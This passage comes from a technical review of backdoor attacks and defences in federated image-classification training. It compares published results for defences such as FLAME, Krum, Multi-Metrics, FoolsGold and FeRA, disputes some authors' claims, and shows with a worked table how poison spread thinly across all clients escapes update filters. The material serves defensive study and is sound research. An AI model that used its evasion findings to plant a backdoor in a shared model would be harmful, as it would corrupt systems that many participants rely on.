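They combined fine-tuning with several existing defences. Krum uses only the one update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Metrics averages the 30% of updates that look most normal on three measures of distance. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. The table gives ASR and clean accuracy with eight malicious clients, using an attack tailored to the defence:

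| Filter | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% / 84.64% | 98.70% / 82.15% |
| FLAME | 98.25% / 80.06% | 13.66% / 74.86% |
| Krum | 99.98% / 79.90% | 26.87% / 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.30% / 78.61% | 35.51% / 79.56% |

Filtering and fine-tuning each failed alone but worked much better together, as the theory predicts. Combining them also reduced the attack success rate to between 12% and 38% on handwritten digits and on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data.

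Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations "undefeated", but they count a defence as broken only when the ASR exceeds 50%. An attack that works on a third of triggered images could still do a lot of harm. Against standard attacks not tailored to the defence, the ASR was mostly between 3% and 4%, so the 35.51% for Multi-Metrics probably reflects a real backdoor.

They also describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which seems inconsistent with the table. The three defended models were 5 to 10 points less accurate than the undefended one. The undefended model was also under attack, so the gap might have been larger in comparison with an unattacked model. The filters alone lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 6.0 points. Fine-tuning lowered it by another 4 to 5 points with FLAME and Krum, but not with Multi-Metrics.

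Norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, with an ASR of 67.86%. Fine-tuning also failed when combined with a defence based on medians of group averages, this time against two malicious clients. The three successful filters discard whole updates, whereas these two defences only limit each update's influence, which may leave too much of the backdoor for fine-tuning to remove.

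### The clean dataset

Fine-tuning in these tests required 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training set. Fenaux and colleagues point out that this is less than the 2,400 images an average client held, so the server is comparable to one trusted client. More data brought almost no benefit. With a much larger clean dataset, the server could train a model by itself and wouldn't need federated learning.

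Dao and colleagues object that federated learning exists to keep data away from the server, and they exclude clean server data from their tests. This objection is more serious in some applications than in others. A company that first trained its model centrally, as in the sketch experiment, may already have suitable data, but a group of hospitals might have none that it could legally share.

*Defending the Edge* describes a defence called FeRA, in which the server runs each client's model on only 64 images and compares the models' internal outputs. These outputs tend to vary unusually little in a poisoned model, because it has to respond consistently to the trigger. FeRA also checks how similar the clients' model weights are and whether any model's outputs have changed by an abnormal amount. It then cuts suspicious clients' aggregation weight to a tenth instead of excluding them, so that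 an honest client flagged by mistake can still contribute.

The 64 images don't have to come from the same task. In one CIFAR-10 test, replacing them with CIFAR-100 images raised the attack success rate from 1.35% to 3.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.26% to 84.47%.

### What defences cost without an attack

The 2025 version of BackFed includes 17 defences. To isolate their effect on accuracy, Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with each of the main defences and no attackers. The table compares these results, apparently for CIFAR-10, with the ASR of two fixed-pattern attacks on that dataset. One attack used ordinary updates over 300 rounds, and the other used enlarged updates in a single round. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, and FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other.

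| Rule for combining updates | Clean accuracy, no attack | ASR, ordinary updates | ASR, enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Median | 54.1% | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| RLR | 27.9% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 86.5% | 100.0% |

Defences that reduced accuracy more didn't reliably give more protection. Median aggregation lowered accuracy by 20.7 points and barely changed the ASR for ordinary updates. FoolsGold reduced the model to random guessing, possibly because honest updates are also similar to one another early in training. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Dao and colleagues again list severe accuracy loss as a reason some defences have limited use.

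Clipping and the trimmed mean did much better against enlarged updates than against ordinary ones, as the theory of update deviation predicts, but Krum did worse. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chose a malicious one. A large deviation therefore helps a filter only if the malicious updates don't form the tightest group.

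They attribute the failure of the median and trimmed mean against ordinary updates to a low poisoning rate. But their attackers poisoned 31% of each batch, about 25 times the rate Syros and colleagues used. This suggests that what counts as a low poisoning rate for a filter depends heavily on the training settings and on how much honest updates vary.

Surprisingly, the trimmed mean raised the ASR from 58.2% to 82.6%. But it stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 under FedAvg. Larger server steps have the same effect, so differences in step size may explain part of this result.

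How much a defence lowers main-task accuracy also depends on when the server switches it on. RLR lowered accuracy by 47 points in BackFed but only 9 in *Defending the Edge*, and FoolsGold lowered it by 65 points in BackFed but only 2 in *Defending the Edge*. In *Defending the Edge*, the model had already trained for 2,000 rounds before the attack. If the defence was off during those rounds, it had much less opportunity to disrupt learning.

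Defences can also reduce main-task accuracy more when client data is uneven. In a test with ten clients that all took part in every round, *Defending the Edge* reports that accuracy under attack with RLR fell from 79.26% on evenly distributed data to 59.94% on uneven data. Without a defence, accuracy fell only from 88.36% to 85.74%. FeRA matched the undefended model on the uneven data but lost 4.2 points in another test with a more uneven split.

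The two studies also report conflicting results on how well defences work. Against a fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10, FLAME held the ASR to 12.47% in *Defending the Edge*, but in BackFed the ASR was 84.2% and FLAME detected only 11.5% of malicious updates. With Multi-Krum, the ASR was 88.42% in *Defending the Edge* and 12.2% in BackFed. At least part of the difference for Multi-Krum arises because BackFed supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. A ranking of defences from a single study is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

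A defence that inspects only updates also can't fully protect against triggers that cause even unpoisoned models to misclassify inputs. In BackFed's comparison on CIFAR-10, the strongest optimised trigger had an attack success rate of 100% under every defence except RLR, where it was 60.8%.

### When most clients hold a little poison

Most filters assume that honest updates outnumber malicious ones. Because the server picks clients at random, this can be false in a given round even if it is true of the whole federation. For a federation with 40% malicious clients and 20 participants per round, Syros and colleagues estimate that malicious clients would be in the majority in about a third of rounds, but their formula overstates the risk. An exact calculation under the same assumptions shows that malicious clients would be in the majority in 13% of rounds and make up at least half of the participants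 in 24%. DROP's record of past behaviour is meant to prevent mistakes in such rounds from building up.

The assumption fails completely when most clients hold some poison, as can happen if they unknowingly collect it from the same outside source. Suppose honest updates normally vary by about one unit, a client with 50% poison deviates by 5 units, and the deviation is proportional to the local rate. A filter discards any update more than 3 units from the average of the others. With ten equal clients, two ways of distributing the same amount of poison give:

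| Where the poison is | Pooled poisoned share | Deviation from a clean update | Push on the model without the filter | Push with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client, 50% of its data | 5% | 5 units | 0.5 units | None |
| All ten clients, 5% of their data | 5% | 0.5 units | 0.5 units | 0.5 units |

In the second row, the filter cannot detect the poisoning because each update is only half a unit from a clean one and there is no clean client for comparison. All ten updates contain the same shift towards the backdoor, so it looks like part of normal training, and their median contains it too.

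A filter can increase the share of poisoned data. If seven of ten equally sized clients have 10% poisoned data and three have none, the pooled share is 7%. The clean clients are the unusual ones, and a filter that discarded all three would raise the share to 10%.

FLTrust avoids part of this problem because its reference comes from the server rather than the majority. But it can only favour some clients over others, and the sketch experiment with ten malicious clients shows that this achieves little when every client is poisoned.

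Defences that don't compare whole clients have a better chance of working without an honest majority. ProtegoFed, for example, filters individual samples before training starts. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't require an honest majority either, although Fenaux and colleagues tested it with at most eight malicious clients out of 20. The server's own data must be clean, however, which is harder to guarantee if the server collects it from the same outside sources as the clients.
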